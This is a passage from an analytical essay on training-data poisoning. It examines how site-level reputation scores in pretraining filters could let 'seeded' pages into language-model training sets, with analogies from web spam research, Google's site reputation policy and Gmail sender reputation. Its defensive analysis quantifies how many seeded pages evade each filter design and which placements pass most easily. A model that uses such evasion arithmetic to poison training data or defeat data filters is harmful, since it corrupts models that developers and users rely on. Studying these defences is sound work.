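A fraudster who makes honest sales to build a reputation has to spend time and supply goods, though the sales also bring in money. Good web pages may now take almost no money or effort to produce, since a language model can write a thousand tidy explanatory articles in an afternoon. Many of these articles would probably score well, and they might even earn advertising income before crawlers visit the site.

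Time is probably the larger burden. Crawlers have to find the site and return to it, and the seeder can't know which snapshots a developer will use or when training will begin. A seeder who doesn't know the filter's w or T also can't work out how many seeded pages the site can include and still pass, and may publish too many and lose them all.

A site can earn a reputation quickly, because about ten pages are enough for a fairly reliable site score. A developer could slow the attack by requiring more pages or a minimum age before a site's score can raise the score of any of its pages. New honest sites would lose little, because their good pages could still pass the filter on their own scores.

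Deduplication also helps, since MinHash may treat articles generated from one template as copies, which leaves fewer good pages to support the site's score. Spreading the same pages over many small sites doesn't increase the number of seeded pages that can pass, and usually reduces it, because shrinkage pulls the scores of small sites down toward the web's average.

### Sites that pose as local news

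Partisan websites that imitate local newspapers look like a real example of trust-building. Such a site would fit the pattern closely if it published weather reports and school sports news for a year before promoting a candidate.

*Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026), an NPR report from before the 2026 US midterm elections, describes a site called the Kalamazoo Beacon. The site presented itself as a news outlet for southwest Michigan, but all 16 of its stories were about one candidate for Congress. This is the best-described recent case, but it doesn't fit the pattern of earning trust before publishing seeded text. The Beacon was one of ten sites that each promoted a single Democrat, within a larger group of 37 identified by the security firm VisionHeight. NPR couldn't establish who ran them, and the Democrats' House campaign committee denied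 involvement.

The Beacon had no routine local coverage to build a reputation with, and it didn't seem to need any. Huo found that ChatGPT cited it at the top of an answer about which candidates in the district cared about affordability, although Google's products avoided promoting the sites. This result doesn't seem to be isolated. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, tested leading chatbots on candidates and issues that partisan lookalike sites had covered. The chatbots cited these sites nearly half the time, according to SEJ's *‘Pink Slime’ Is Infecting AI Chatbots Ahead of the Midterms* (2026).

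Both findings are about chatbots that search the web while answering, so they offer little evidence about what gets through a pretraining filter. There seems to be no documented case of anyone raising a site's page scores in order to seed training data, so for now these sites are only an analogy. They do show that people will set up networks of imitation news sites to influence what AI systems tell voters. Even a site that mixed routine and partisan stories would be weak evidence of trust-building, because the routine stories might be there to convince human readers.

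Smoothing would make little difference to a site like the Beacon if its 16 stories all score about the same.

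## Site-wide scores in web search and email filtering

Search engines and mail providers have rated sources for about two decades. Spammers have good reason to look for a way around each new defence, because they can profit as soon as a page tops the search results or a message reaches an inbox. The companies publish little about how their filters work, partly to avoid helping spammers. The most detailed public experiment comes from researchers at Yahoo and an Italian research institute.

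### Judging hosts by their pages and their neighbours

In *Know your Neighbors*, Castillo, Donato and colleagues tried to detect web spam, pages designed to rank higher in search results than they deserve. They used a May 2006 crawl of British sites, with 77.9 million pages on about 11,400 hosts. Volunteers spent about five minutes on each host they judged and labelled it normal, borderline or spam. Of the 6,552 hosts evaluated, 62% were normal and 22% were spam.

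Castillo and colleagues measured 24 features of each page's text, such as the number of words, how much the text could be compressed (repetitive text compresses well) and how many of its words were popular search terms. They described each host with 96 features: the 24 from its home page, the 24 from its page with the highest PageRank, and the mean and variance of each feature over all its pages. A single site score would lose most of this information. For instance, if a host has a respectable home page and thousands of pages of keywords, the home page's features will be very different from the host's means. They do not report how much the variance contributed by itself.

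A set of decision trees, trained on the text features plus 140 features based on links, voted on whether each host was spam. Their F-measure (F1) for detecting spam was 0.723, compared with 0.683 using only the text features and 0.659 using only the link features.

They then smoothed the predictions across hosts that link to each other, not across the pages of one host. This makes sense because spam hosts tend to have spam neighbours. For more than 85% of spam hosts, over 70% of the labelled hosts linking to them were also spam. For more than 75% of normal hosts, under 20% of the labelled hosts linking to them were spam.

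Castillo and colleagues tried three methods:

- Clustering. Software divided the hosts into 1,000 groups with many links inside each group. If the average prediction for a group was clearly spam or clearly normal, every host in it received that label.
- Propagation. Each host kept a fixed share of its own prediction, and the rest came from hosts linked to it.
- Retraining. The average prediction for a host's neighbours became an extra feature, and the researchers trained the trees again. A second pass repeated this with the new predictions.

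| Method | Spam hosts caught | Normal hosts wrongly flagged | F-measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 78.7% | 5.7% | 0.723 |
| Clustering | 76.9% | 5.0% | 0.728 |
| Propagation (best version) | 75.0% | 4.3% | 0.733 |
| Retraining, first pass | 85.2% | 6.1% | 0.750 |
| Retraining, second pass | 88.4% | 6.3% | 0.763 |

Clustering is like setting w = 0 for every host in a clear-cut group, since a host's own prediction no longer matters. One group consisted of 17 shopping hosts under the same registered domain, cheapcat.co.uk. Volunteers had labelled six spam and two normal, and left nine unlabelled, so any single label for the group would be inconsistent with at least two of their labels.

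Propagation worked best with light smoothing. It improved results when each host kept 70% to 90% of its own prediction, although one version lowered the F-measure to 0.716 even in that range. Retraining does not fix the weight given to neighbours, so the trees could learn when to rely on them. After two passes, the trees caught 97 more of every 1,000 spam hosts than before smoothing and wrongly flagged 6 more of every 1,000 normal ones. More passes did not help much.

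Smoothing also improved a less accurate classifier more. When Castillo and colleagues used a single tree instead of a vote among trees, clustering raised the F-measure by 0.027, from 0.646 to 0.673, compared with a rise of 0.005 for the voting trees. This fits the page-weight formula, which gives the group more weight when individual scores are noisier.

The experiment is much less informative about isolated seeded pages, because each host had only one label. A university site with four spam pages would probably have counted as normal. The dataset treated all hosts ending in .ac.uk, .gov.uk and several other official suffixes as normal without anyone checking them. Spammers do target reputable sites. Spirin and Han's *Survey on Web Spam Detection* mentions a website for prospective computer science students that hijackers filled with pornographic links in 2006. It also describes spammers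 who buy expired domain names to benefit from the previous owner's reputation until search engines notice the change.

Links might also be a weaker clue for seeded text than for search spam. Search spammers link their sites together because links can improve a site's ranking, whereas a seeder only needs a crawler to find the page.

### Low-quality pages and the rest of the site

Google began to assess the quality of whole sites more aggressively in early 2011, with a change called Panda. According to eWeek's *Google Algorithm Change Targets Content Farms*, Google expected it to affect 12% of search results. Observers thought one target might be eHow, a how-to site with both solid and poor articles. Its owner, Demand Media, said it had seen no material net effect on its business. That April, Google extended the change to all English-language users and began to use data on which sites people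 had blocked, according to Google's *High-quality sites algorithm goes global, incorporates user feedback* (2011).

In May 2011, Google's *More guidance on building high-quality sites* warned that low-quality content on some parts of a website could affect the whole site's rankings. It advised owners to remove poor pages, improve them, merge them into more useful ones or move them to a different domain. The gardening site has the same problem under the mean rule, because two junk pages can make the pruning page fail. But a site owner can notice a fall in search traffic and respond, while the retired teacher would never know that a training filter had dropped the page.

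The same announcement listed questions Google's engineers ask themselves when writing these algorithms, such as whether a reader would trust the article, whether it contains factual errors and whether it has been mass-produced across a network of sites. Google did not reveal which signals it used to answer these questions, so that people could not exploit them. Its advice is good evidence that a large search engine let some pages affect the ranking of others, but it does not show how strong the effect was or how often it was fair.

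### Third-party pages on trusted sites

If a site's reputation helps all its pages, space on a reputable site becomes valuable. ITIF's *Google’s Spam Policy Change Shows the Costs of DMA Compliance* (2026) gives the example of a medical website that hosts someone else's low-quality page promoting online casinos. Such a page is very similar to a low-scoring seeded page on a good site, except that the site's owner has usually agreed to host it.

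In March 2024, Google announced a policy against "site reputation abuse". Practical Ecommerce's *Google's Site Reputation Abuse Policy, Explained* describes the original version as covering third-party pages that a site published with little or no oversight to manipulate rankings. Many sites had some involvement in such pages through partnerships or licensing deals. That November, Google's *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) removed involvement as a defence, banning third-party pages meant to exploit the host's ranking signals however closely the host supervised them. Freelance articles, properly marked affiliate links and other third-party content without that purpose remained acceptable.

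Human reviewers enforced the policy. Search Engine Roundtable reported in November 2024 that Google hoped to automate enforcement eventually but had not yet done so. The delay is understandable because the policy depends on who produced a page and why, which the text alone may not reveal. A developer filtering data from hundreds of thousands of hosts could investigate few of their business arrangements by hand.

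Google has automatic systems that look for sections of a site that are independent of the main content or very different from it, and treat each one as a separate site. Google says that such a section may lose traffic even if it broke no rules, because it no longer benefits from the main site's reputation. It gives no figures for how accurately the systems find these sections.

Publishers objected strongly to the manual penalties. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday*, explains that news organisations ordinarily earn income from sponsored sections, affiliate reviews and commercial partnerships, and a penalty could remove a news organisation from search results almost overnight. In November 2025, the European Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest technology platforms. Commissioner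 Teresa Ribera said the aim was partly to make sure news publishers weren't losing important revenue at a difficult time, according to European Interest's *Commission investigates Google for demoting media publishers’ content in search results*. The investigation, which Google called misguided, could have led to a fine of up to 10% of the company's global annual turnover.

Google proposed changes in the spring of 2026, and a new approach took effect on August 30. Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) says that manual penalties no longer affect results for people searching in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein). Instead, Google may separate the section from the rest of the site so that, over time, it ranks independently. The penalties still apply elsewhere. The Express Tribune's *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* (2026)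 reports that a Commission spokesman welcomed what he called the repeal of an unfair policy and said the Commission would monitor the new one. The Commission does not appear to have formally closed the investigation.

Rijo (2026), in *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30*, points out that a penalty pushes a page below its natural position, while separating the page from its host site only removes the help it was getting from that site. Suppose a newspaper's site averages 0.8, its coupon pages all score 0.4, the threshold is T = 0.5, and each page's own score has weight w = 0.3. With the newspaper's reputation, each coupon page gets 0.12 + 0.56 = 0.68 and passes. As a separate site, the coupon section averages 0.4 and its pages fail. Coupon pages that scored 0.6 would pass either way, so only a penalty could remove them.

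Scoring a section separately from the rest of its site is the more useful idea for a training filter because it doesn't require proof of motive. It works only if the seeded pages form a recognisable section, such as a coupon directory or a sponsored blog. Four seeded articles scattered among a newspaper's ordinary articles would still benefit from the newspaper's reputation.

### Sender reputation in Gmail

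Email filters have a similar problem, with messages in place of pages and senders in place of sites. *Sender Reputation in a Large Webmail Service* (Taylor, 2006) describes how Gmail rated the domains that send mail. Because anyone can type a false sender's address, Gmail first used two authentication systems to check whether a message came from the domain it named. A summary of the paper on the Boston Linux & Unix mailing list, *Gmail's spam filtering* (2007), reports that Gmail could authenticate 74% of legitimate mail and about 40% of spam. Passing the check was therefore only weak evidence that a sender was honest, but it let Gmail keep a record of the mail each domain had sent.

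The record was a percentage from 0 to 100, with 0 for a sender that sent only spam. It combined Gmail's automatic classifications of the sender's past messages with corrections from users, who could click a button to mark a message as spam or as legitimate. For example, if 940 of a sender's 1,000 messages counted as legitimate after users' corrections, its reputation would be about 94%.

Gmail treated mail as spam if the sender's reputation was below about 5% and accepted it if the reputation was above about 80%. A statistical filter judged messages from senders in between. At the extremes, the sender's reputation alone decided the outcome, as if w were 0. This saved a lot of work because most senders were at one end or the other. Buchheit (2007), in *Email blackmail is unnecessary*, quotes Taylor's example of eBay, whose reputation of 98.2 was high enough for Gmail to accept its mail automatically.

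A training filter that copied these rules would accept almost anything from a site with a good score. That may have been a reasonable risk with eBay, which controls its own mail and would lose a valuable privilege by sending spam. It would be a bad risk with a forum that had the same score, because the people who post there have much less to lose.

A new sender has no record, so its first messages would presumably have to go to the statistical filter. Senders whose behaviour changes are more difficult. If a sender had 10,000 good messages and then sent only spam, its plain percentage of good messages wouldn't fall below 80% until it had sent more than 2,500 spam messages. In *The War Against Spam*, a later account of Google's defences, Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen say that reputations could change very quickly in some circumstances. They don't explain how, though a forgetting factor would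 have this effect. They also report that the source and content of a spam campaign could change from hour to hour, and that responding quickly to new campaigns remained a challenge.

Taylor and colleagues describe how spammers responded to sender reputation by moving to free email services, whose mail passed authentication and came from a reputable domain. The spammers used software to create thousands of accounts and got people to solve the puzzles meant to block automated sign-ups. Some of those people were paid, and others may not have known what they were helping with. Google then had to detect spam leaving its own service, which was harder than detecting incoming spam because it often couldn't find out whether recipients considered a message spam.

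Blogging services and open forums are exposed to the same tactic if a filter pools all their users. Pooling can also hurt honest users. Google still warns in *Top 10 Gmail sender issues* that when several senders share a domain, all of them can end up with a poor reputation or have trouble getting their mail delivered.

### How similar is a training filter?

The biggest difference from email filtering is that nobody reads a training set and corrects the filter's mistakes. Taylor argued that email senders with a reputation near zero really were spammers, because users would otherwise have marked their messages as not spam and raised the score. A site owner isn't told when a training data filter drops the site, and a user who notices that a model favours one company has no button that identifies the page responsible.

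Even Gmail's feedback had large gaps, though a partial check on a filter's mistakes is much better than none. Taylor and colleagues note that many users rarely or never reported spam, and that many hardly ever checked their spam folders for legitimate mail. If fewer than half of recipients reported a new kind of spam, a careless training process could treat most of those messages as legitimate.

Without corrections, a reputation system that counts its own past decisions can reinforce its mistakes. On the gardening site, 80% of pages pass on their own scores, but smoothing with w = 0.3 and the mean as the site score makes all ten pass. If the developer then recalculated the share of passing pages from the smoothed scores, it would rise to 100% without any new evidence. A developer can avoid this by always calculating site scores from the original page scores.

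Search engines and mail providers can also reverse their decisions quickly. According to Search Engine Roundtable, Google had begun enforcing its site reputation policy by May 7, 2024, and had lifted some of the penalties by May 13. Site owners receive a notice, can ask Google to reconsider and, since August 2026, can in some cases take a dispute to mediation. Once a model has trained on seeded pages, its developer cannot fix the problem as quickly.

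Slow feedback also makes seeding harder. A spammer can see within hours whether a message has arrived or a page has risen in the rankings, and adjust the next attempt. Taylor and colleagues decided against sorting the spam folder by score because spammers would have used the order to test their messages. A seeder may wait months for a new model and still not know whether it was trained on a particular page. Page scores are easier to test because several widely used quality classifiers are public, but working out a site score from outside also requires knowing which pages the developer has crawled and how it combines their scores.

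Wrongly rejecting something also does less harm in a training filter. If Gmail hides a job offer, its user may lose the job, so it makes sense to deliver a doubtful message when the sender has a trustworthy record. A training filter that already discards nine pages out of ten loses very little by dropping one more, unless it keeps dropping the same kind of page. The case for keeping a doubtful page because of its site is therefore much weaker.

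## Spread of scores within a site as a warning sign

Two sites can have the same mean score but very different pages. One might have 200 articles that all score about 0.8, while the other mixes excellent guides with junk. The spread of a site's page scores, measured as variance or standard deviation, captures this difference. It might also point to planted text, since an unusually high spread could mean that someone has added foreign pages to an otherwise uniform site, and an unusually low one could mean that a single template produced every page.

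Neither anomaly is strong evidence by itself. Spread seems more useful for deciding how much to smooth a site's pages than for catching seeders.

### Pages that are too alike

The best-known work on low spread is *Spam, Damn Spam, and Statistics*, a 2004 Microsoft paper by Fetterly, Manasse and Najork. They proposed that machine-made spam differs statistically from ordinary web pages. They examined properties such as links, page content and how quickly pages change, and found that outliers were "highly likely to be caused by web spam".

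They used two crawls. *Using Statistics to Detect Search Engine Optimization Spam* (2011), a later summary, reports that one contained 429 million pages from the summer of 2002 and the other followed 150 million addresses from November 2002 to February 2003. The researchers inspected samples of 535 and 751 pages by hand and judged 6.9% and 8.1% to be spam. These rates are for the crawls in general, not for the outliers.

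One of the properties was the variance in word count among a site's pages. Manasse, Fetterly and Najork (2006) explain in their patent application *Content evaluation* that near-zero variance suggests a template. A program that inserts different keywords into the same page might produce pages of 411, 412, 412, 412 and 413 words, with a variance of 0.4. Five pages written by hand might have 150, 300, 420, 700 and 1,400 words, with a variance of about 195,000.

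Word counts are not page scores, and nobody can now score those pages with a modern classifier. Fetterly and colleagues kept the full text of only 0.1% of the pages from one crawl and none from the other, as a critic pointed out in the 2004 forum thread *MSN Search Claims to Freeze Out Web Spam*.

A site's page scores can also have a low spread because their mean is close to 0 or 1. On a scale from 0 to 1, a site with mean m can't have a variance above m(1 − m). A site that averages 0.0005, as the median English host does under the classifier by Li and colleagues, can't have a standard deviation above about 0.022, however varied its pages are. A developer should therefore compare a site's spread only with that of sites that have a similar mean.

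Mass production is no longer unusual either. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) estimates that among sites with at least 15 suitable English pages in Common Crawl, the share whose prose is mostly written by language models rose from 2.0% in late 2022 to 20.9% in early 2026. He and Govindan consider these figures lower bounds because the free detector they used misses text from the newest models. If at least a fifth of such sites are mostly machine-written, signs of machine production are very weak evidence that someone is trying to influence a future model. Language models can also vary the length and wording of pages in ways the old templates couldn't.

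### How much seeded pages widen the spread

High spread is more relevant to isolated seeded pages. Suppose a site's honest pages have variance σ², and a share ε of all its pages are seeded. The seeded pages vary among themselves by the same amount, but their mean score is Δ away from the honest mean. The mean of the whole site then lies εΔ from the honest mean and (1 − ε)Δ from the seeded mean. Averaging the squares of these distances over all pages gives the added variance:

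(1 − ε) × (εΔ)² + ε × ((1 − ε)Δ)² = ε(1 − ε)Δ²

If four pages on a 200-page site are seeded (ε = 2%) and score 0.6 below the honest pages, they add 0.02 × 0.98 × 0.36 = 0.0071 to the variance of the site's scores. If the honest pages have a standard deviation of 0.15, the site's variance rises from 0.0225 to 0.0296, and its standard deviation rises only to 0.172. The result is the same if the seeded pages score 0.6 above the honest pages, because Δ is squared.

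If scores are roughly normal, a variance estimated from n pages has a standard error of about σ²√(2/(n − 1)), which is 0.0023 for 200 pages. The four seeded pages therefore raise the variance by about three standard errors. That would be good evidence if the developer knew how much the scores of this site's honest pages normally vary.

In practice the developer has to compare the site with other sites, and the spread of scores varies far more than this from one honest site to another. Suppose the standard deviations of honest sites are roughly normally distributed, with a mean of 0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.05. A third of honest sites would then have a standard deviation above 0.172.

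The signal vanishes as the seeded pages' scores approach those of their neighbours. If Δ is 0.1, the standard deviation rises from 0.15 to 0.151, and if Δ is zero, it doesn't change.

Spread works better against trust-building attacks, because the seeder needs a larger share of the site. With a page weight of 0.3, a site with 1,000 good pages could carry 400 seeded ones that score 0.6 lower. Those 400 pages would raise the standard deviation of its scores from 0.15 to 0.31, which only about one honest site in 1,400 would match under the same assumptions. The added variance is greatest when half the pages are seeded and falls beyond that, so a site with only seeded pages may look uniform.

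### Honest sites with mixed pages

Suppose a developer has 500,000 honest sites, about as many as Ostendorff studied, and 100 sites that each have four seeded pages among 200. The developer flags every site whose page scores have a standard deviation above about 0.27, which only 1% of honest sites exceed. This would flag 5,000 honest sites and about 2% of the seeded ones, so the developer would have two real cases among some 5,000 flagged sites. Even if a test with the same false alarm rate caught all 100 seeded sites, about 98% of the sites it flagged would be honest.

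He and Govindan give a similar warning about machine-written sites. If 5% of sites were machine-written and a detector wrongly flagged 1% of the others, about a sixth of its flags would be wrong, even if it caught every machine-written site. In the example here, seeded sites are 250 times rarer than that, and the true rate is unknown.

A large developer could spend five minutes checking each of 5,000 sites, which would take about 420 hours in total. But reviewers would mostly find ordinary mixed sites, and they might not recognise a fluent seeded page.

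Honest sites can have a high spread for many reasons. A forum contains both careful answers and one-line replies. A newspaper archive may include old scanned articles full of text-recognition errors, and a shop may have buying guides next to bare product listings. A site in several languages may get very different scores for each language.

These ordinary mixtures can easily add more variance than seeding does. In an earlier example, a host had 40 guides that averaged 4.1 and 200 forum posts that averaged 1.9. The difference between the two sections alone adds 0.67 to the variance. Four seeded pages among 200 would add only 0.18, even if they scored 3 points below the rest. On a very small site, a couple of odd pages can widen the spread a lot. Two junk pages scoring 0 would raise the standard deviation of the ten-page gardening site from 0.67 to 1.44.

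Manasse and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with another of their measures. An unusually large number of host names at one internet address can indicate spam, but it can also indicate an online community or a service that hosts personal pages.

A developer can reduce false alarms by comparing forums with other forums, measuring spread separately for each language and section, and combining several measures. In *Detecting Spam Web Pages through Content Analysis*, Ntoulas, Najork and colleagues (2006) judged 17,168 English pages by hand and found that 13.8% were spam. Longer pages were more likely to be spam, but at almost every length most pages were not, so word count alone would have produced many false alarms. A classifier that combined several such measures caught 86.2% of the spam. By their figures, about 91% of the 2,236 pages it flagged were spam.

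That result depended on thousands of hand-labelled examples and on spam being common. Nobody seems to have a comparable collection of seeded pages. If only one page in 10,000 had been spam, more than 99% of the flags would have been wrong at the same error rates.

### Looking beyond the variance

A tail count, unlike variance, identifies the pages responsible for a site's spread. The developer counts the pages that score far from the site's median, perhaps by more than three standard deviations. If the honest pages average 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.15, these are the pages that score below 0.35. With normally distributed scores, fewer than one of the 196 honest pages would score that low by chance, compared with three or all four of the seeded pages. Real scores usually have more extreme values than a normal distribution, so honest contact pages and error messages would show up too.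 But a reviewer would have a handful of pages to read instead of a whole site.

Extreme values tend to be informative but rare. Ntoulas and colleagues found that pages with titles of 24 words or more were more likely to be spam than not, but only 1.2% of pages had titles that long.

Another option is to check whether the scores form two separate peaks. This distinguishes a site with two kinds of pages from one whose quality varies gradually. It could work well for a site with 1,000 good pages and 400 seeded ones, but four seeded pages are too few to form a clear peak. Two peaks also don't show which group was seeded, or whether either was, since the host with guides and forum posts would have two peaks as well.

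He and Govindan's detector uses more of the distribution. They score each page by how likely a language model is to have written it, then describe the site by the nine scores below which 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of its pages fall. A simple classifier uses these nine scores to decide whether the site is mostly machine-written. *Did I Just Browse A Website Written by LLMs?* (2025) describes the same approach and states its underlying assumption, that a site's pages tend to come from similar processes.

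Pooling pages cut the share of machine-written sites that the classifier missed from 15.2% with one page per site to 1.5% with 15. With 15 pages, it wrongly flagged only 0.12% of human-written sites. One of these was a site that hosts the Bible, because detectors tend to flag text that their own models have memorised.

However, the method is meant for sites where most pages have the same origin. A random sample of 15 pages from a site of 200 would miss all four seeded pages 73% of the time. Even if the developer used every page, the four would only lower the 10% mark from about 0.61 to 0.59 in the example above, and the other eight numbers would change even less.

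Change over time may be a better clue. In *A Large-Scale Study of the Evolution of Web Pages*, Fetterly, Manasse and colleagues (2004) downloaded about 150 million pages every week for 11 weeks and found that spam made German pages change much faster than expected. In their patent application, they propose measuring how much of each page stays the same from one download to the next, and flagging sites whose pages change too much on average.

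For detecting seeded text, comparing a site's new pages with its old ones is more useful than measuring the spread across the whole site. Suppose a site with 1,000 good pages adds 25 seeded ones that average 0.2. The standard deviation of the whole site rises only to 0.176, which is unremarkable. But the developer would expect the newest 25 pages to average about 0.8, with a standard error of only 0.15/√25 = 0.03, so an average of 0.2 is far outside the expected range. An honest forum with a steady mixture of good and bad posts would not show such a drop, though a site with a new owner or a new section might. A seeder who mixes seeded pages with good ones would produce a smaller drop.

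All of these measures fail if the seeded pages have ordinary scores. A developer could instead measure spread in topic or style, for example by having a model turn each page into a list of numbers that represents its content and finding the pages farthest from the site's average. An article promoting a political candidate would then stand out on the gardening site even if its quality score were average, though it would not stand out in a newspaper. Castillo and colleagues used a simple version of this idea when they gave their spam classifier the variance of 24 text properties.

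### What it costs to keep the spread normal

A limit on spread would make some trust-building attacks harder. If a developer refused to smooth any site with a standard deviation above 0.27, a site with 1,000 good pages could include about 190 seeded pages that score 0.6 lower, compared with 400 without the limit. Those 190 pages are fewer than the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed for a backdoor. To include 400, the seeder would need about 2,100 good pages, or several sites. This would add work, but probably not a prohibitive amount, since a language model can easily produce good pages.

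The limit does not detect seeded pages that score only slightly below the threshold. If seeded pages score 0.45 on a site whose other pages average 0.8, the standard deviation peaks at 0.23, when half the pages are seeded, which is still below the limit.

The spread of scores is even less likely to expose someone who plants pages on another person's site. Four pages rarely make a site's spread unusual, and a forum with widely varying scores would hide many more. Pages that match the quality of a good site take more effort to write, but they leave its spread unchanged and would pass the filter anyway.

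### Google's measure of spread

Google has at least recorded this kind of information. King (2024), in *Secrets from the Algorithm*, reported that the company had accidentally published internal documentation for its search systems in a public code repository. The documentation lists a field called siteQualityStddev, described there as an estimate of the "spread of the page-level PQ ratings of a site". PQ presumably stands for page quality.

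The documentation distinguishes the field for the spread of page scores from the one that estimates the error in the site's own score. If a site has 10,000 pages whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.25, the standard error of the mean is only 0.0025, so the developer knows the average almost exactly but still knows little about any single page. Another field records when part of a host has no score of its own and uses an average from the other parts.

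Google confirmed that the documents were authentic but warned that they were outdated and incomplete, according to heise online's *Accidental look behind the scenes*. MediaPost's *Google Says Leaked Search Docs Are Real, But Cautions Industry On Context* reports that Google declined to explain the details. The Verge, as quoted by Slashdot, noted that some of the listed data might never have been used to rank pages. The leak is therefore good evidence that Google defined a measure of spread, but it doesn't indicate whether Google treated a high spread as suspicious.

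### Letting the spread set the page weight

A developer can use the spread of a site's scores without suspecting the site of wrongdoing. If the site's pages really do vary a lot in quality, its average is a poor guide to any one of them, so each page's own score should get more weight.

The best page weight is the share of the variation within a site that is real rather than scoring error. If V is the variance of a site's page scores, and the scoring error has the same variance on every site, this becomes

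w = 1 − error / V

with w set to 0 if V is smaller than the error. Suppose the error variance is 0.01575, which makes w = 0.3 for a site with a standard deviation of 0.15. Other sites then get these weights:

| Standard deviation of page scores | Page weight (w) |
|---|---|
| 0.13 | 0.07 |
| 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 0.20 | 0.61 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.30 | 0.83 |

This severely limits the trust-building attack, because the site's spread increases as the seeder adds low-scoring pages, and its reputation then counts for less. A site with 1,000 good pages that average 0.8 can get only 24 seeded pages that score 0.2 past the filter, compared with 400 when w is fixed at 0.3. The rule also harms honest sites much less than a spread limit that excludes them. If a forum has a high spread, the filter judges its posts mostly on their own scores, much as it would without smoothing.

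The spread of scores is less reliable against isolated pages. Four seeded pages that score 0.2 on a good 200-page site raise the page weight, w, from 0.3 to 0.47. This lowers their smoothed scores from 0.61 to 0.51, so they still pass. With a fifth seeded page, all five would have smoothed scores of 0.49 and fail. A single seeded page is most likely to pass, particularly on a large, uniform site, where w is close to 0 and the page's own score has little effect. A minimum page weight of 0.5 would stop a page that scores 0.2 on the 200-page site.

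The formula also depends on the scoring error being about the same everywhere. If a classifier is unreliable on forum posts, its mistakes will make their scores vary more, and the formula will treat that extra variation as real differences in quality. It will then apply the least smoothing to these unreliable scores, which would benefit most from it. A developer could avoid this by estimating the error separately for each type of site.

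The variance estimate for a small site also needs adjusting. With ten pages, its standard error is nearly half the variance itself, so the page weight could be far too high or too low by chance. The estimate can be shrunk, as site means are, but toward the typical variance of similar sites.

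## Using page and site scores together

With smoothing, a good site's reputation can raise a bad page's score above the threshold, and a bad site's can lower a good page's score below it. A developer can also combine the two scores so that the filter never admits a page that would have failed on its own.

### Five designs and four pages

The main options are:

- Page score only. Each page passes or fails by its own score.
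- Site score only. All the pages on a site pass or fail together.
- Smoothing. The page's score moves toward the site's score, up or down.
- Minimum. The page gets the lower of its own score and its site's score, so a reputation can lower a page's score but never raise it.
- Candidate selection. The site score decides which sites to consider, and each page on those sites must then pass by its own score, roughly as in FineMath and DeepSeekMath. The example uses a lenient site cut-off of 0.2.

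The table applies each design to four pages, with T = 0.5 and w = 0.3. It takes the site scores as given. The number in brackets is the score the filter compares with T.

| Design | Seeded page, 0.9 on a site at 0.3 | Seeded page, 0.2 on a site at 0.8 | Seeded page, 0.8 on a site at 0.8 | Honest page, 0.9 on a site at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page score only | Kept (0.90) | Dropped (0.20) | Kept (0.80) | Kept (0.90) |
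| Site score only | Dropped (0.30) | Kept (0.80) | Kept (0.80) | Dropped (0.30) |
| Smoothing | Dropped (0.48) | Kept (0.62) | Kept (0.80) | Dropped (0.48) |
| Minimum | Dropped (0.30) | Dropped (0.20) | Kept (0.80) | Dropped (0.30) |
| Candidate selection | Kept (0.90) | Dropped (0.20) | Kept (0.80) | Kept (0.90) |

Only the minimum rule stops both the polished seeded page on the poor site and the poor seeded page on the good site, but it also drops the honest page. Like every other design, it misses the seeded page that is as good as its neighbours.

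The honest page and the polished seeded page have the same page score and the same site score, so they get the same result in every row. No other formula based on these two scores could separate them. Training a classifier to combine the scores, as Castillo and colleagues did with neighbours' averages, wouldn't help either. The developer has to keep both kinds of page or drop both, and the better choice depends on how common each kind is. If one in 1,000 pages with these scores is seeded, dropping them all removes 999 honest pages for each seeded one.

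It can also help to work out what score a page needs on a given site. Rearranging the smoothing formula gives

page score needed = (T − (1 − w) × site score) / w

A page needs a score of 0.97 to pass on the site scoring 0.3, but every page passes on the site scoring 0.8, because the formula puts the required page score at −0.2. Under the minimum rule, a page on the site scoring 0.8 needs 0.5, and no page on the site scoring 0.3 can pass. Candidate selection with a site cut-off of 0.5 would give the same results as the minimum rule, so the two designs differ only in how strict the site cut-off is.

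### Reputations that can only lower a score

Any page that passes the minimum rule would also pass a filter that used page scores alone with the same T, so building up a site's reputation can't get a seeded page through if the page's own score is too low. It can still help a seeder with polished pages, because those pass only if the site also scores at least T. If the developer lowers T to make up for the text lost under the minimum rule, pages that the page-only filter would have rejected at the original T may get through.

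The minimum rule would also lose a lot of text. Suppose scores are normally distributed, half of their variance lies between sites, and the developer knows each site's average exactly. If T is set to select the top 10% of pages by page score, the rule would drop about 78% of those pages, because few sites average above T. If a site only had to reach the average for the whole web, the filter would drop about 5% of them. A lenient site cut-off therefore seems much better than using T for both tests, although it would let through more polished pages on mediocre sites.

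A softer version of the minimum rule takes the lower of the page score and the smoothed score, so a good site score still can't raise a bad page's score. If a page scores 0.9 on a site that scores 0.4, the minimum rule gives it 0.4 and it fails. The softer version gives it 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.55, and it passes.

Neither version corrects the error when the classifier scores a page too low. Both reject the pruning page, which scores 2.0 on a site that averages 3.5, although smoothing with w = 0.3 would have kept it.

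The minimum rule needs an exception for small sites. A two-page site with a mean of 3.5 has a shrunk score of 2.73, so with T = 3 the rule would drop both pages even if each was good enough by itself. Using page scores alone until a site has enough pages would be fairer. A seeder could exploit this by spreading pages over many tiny sites, but each page would still have to pass on its own score.

Under the minimum rule, anyone who can post on a site could also fill it with junk to lower its score and keep its good pages out of training data. Using the median page score as the site score would make this harder, especially on large sites.

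Candidate selection mostly saves computing time, because the developer doesn't have to score every page on a rejected site. If the developer judges sites from small samples, it will reject some of them by chance. Three random pages from the gardening site would average less than 3 about one time in 12, and the developer would lose the whole site. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* warns that favouring high-scoring hosts could reduce coverage of languages, regions and kinds of text that the classifiers underrate. It suggests reserving part of the crawl for wider exploration, though nobody has tested how well that works.

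### Evidence that the two levels complement each other

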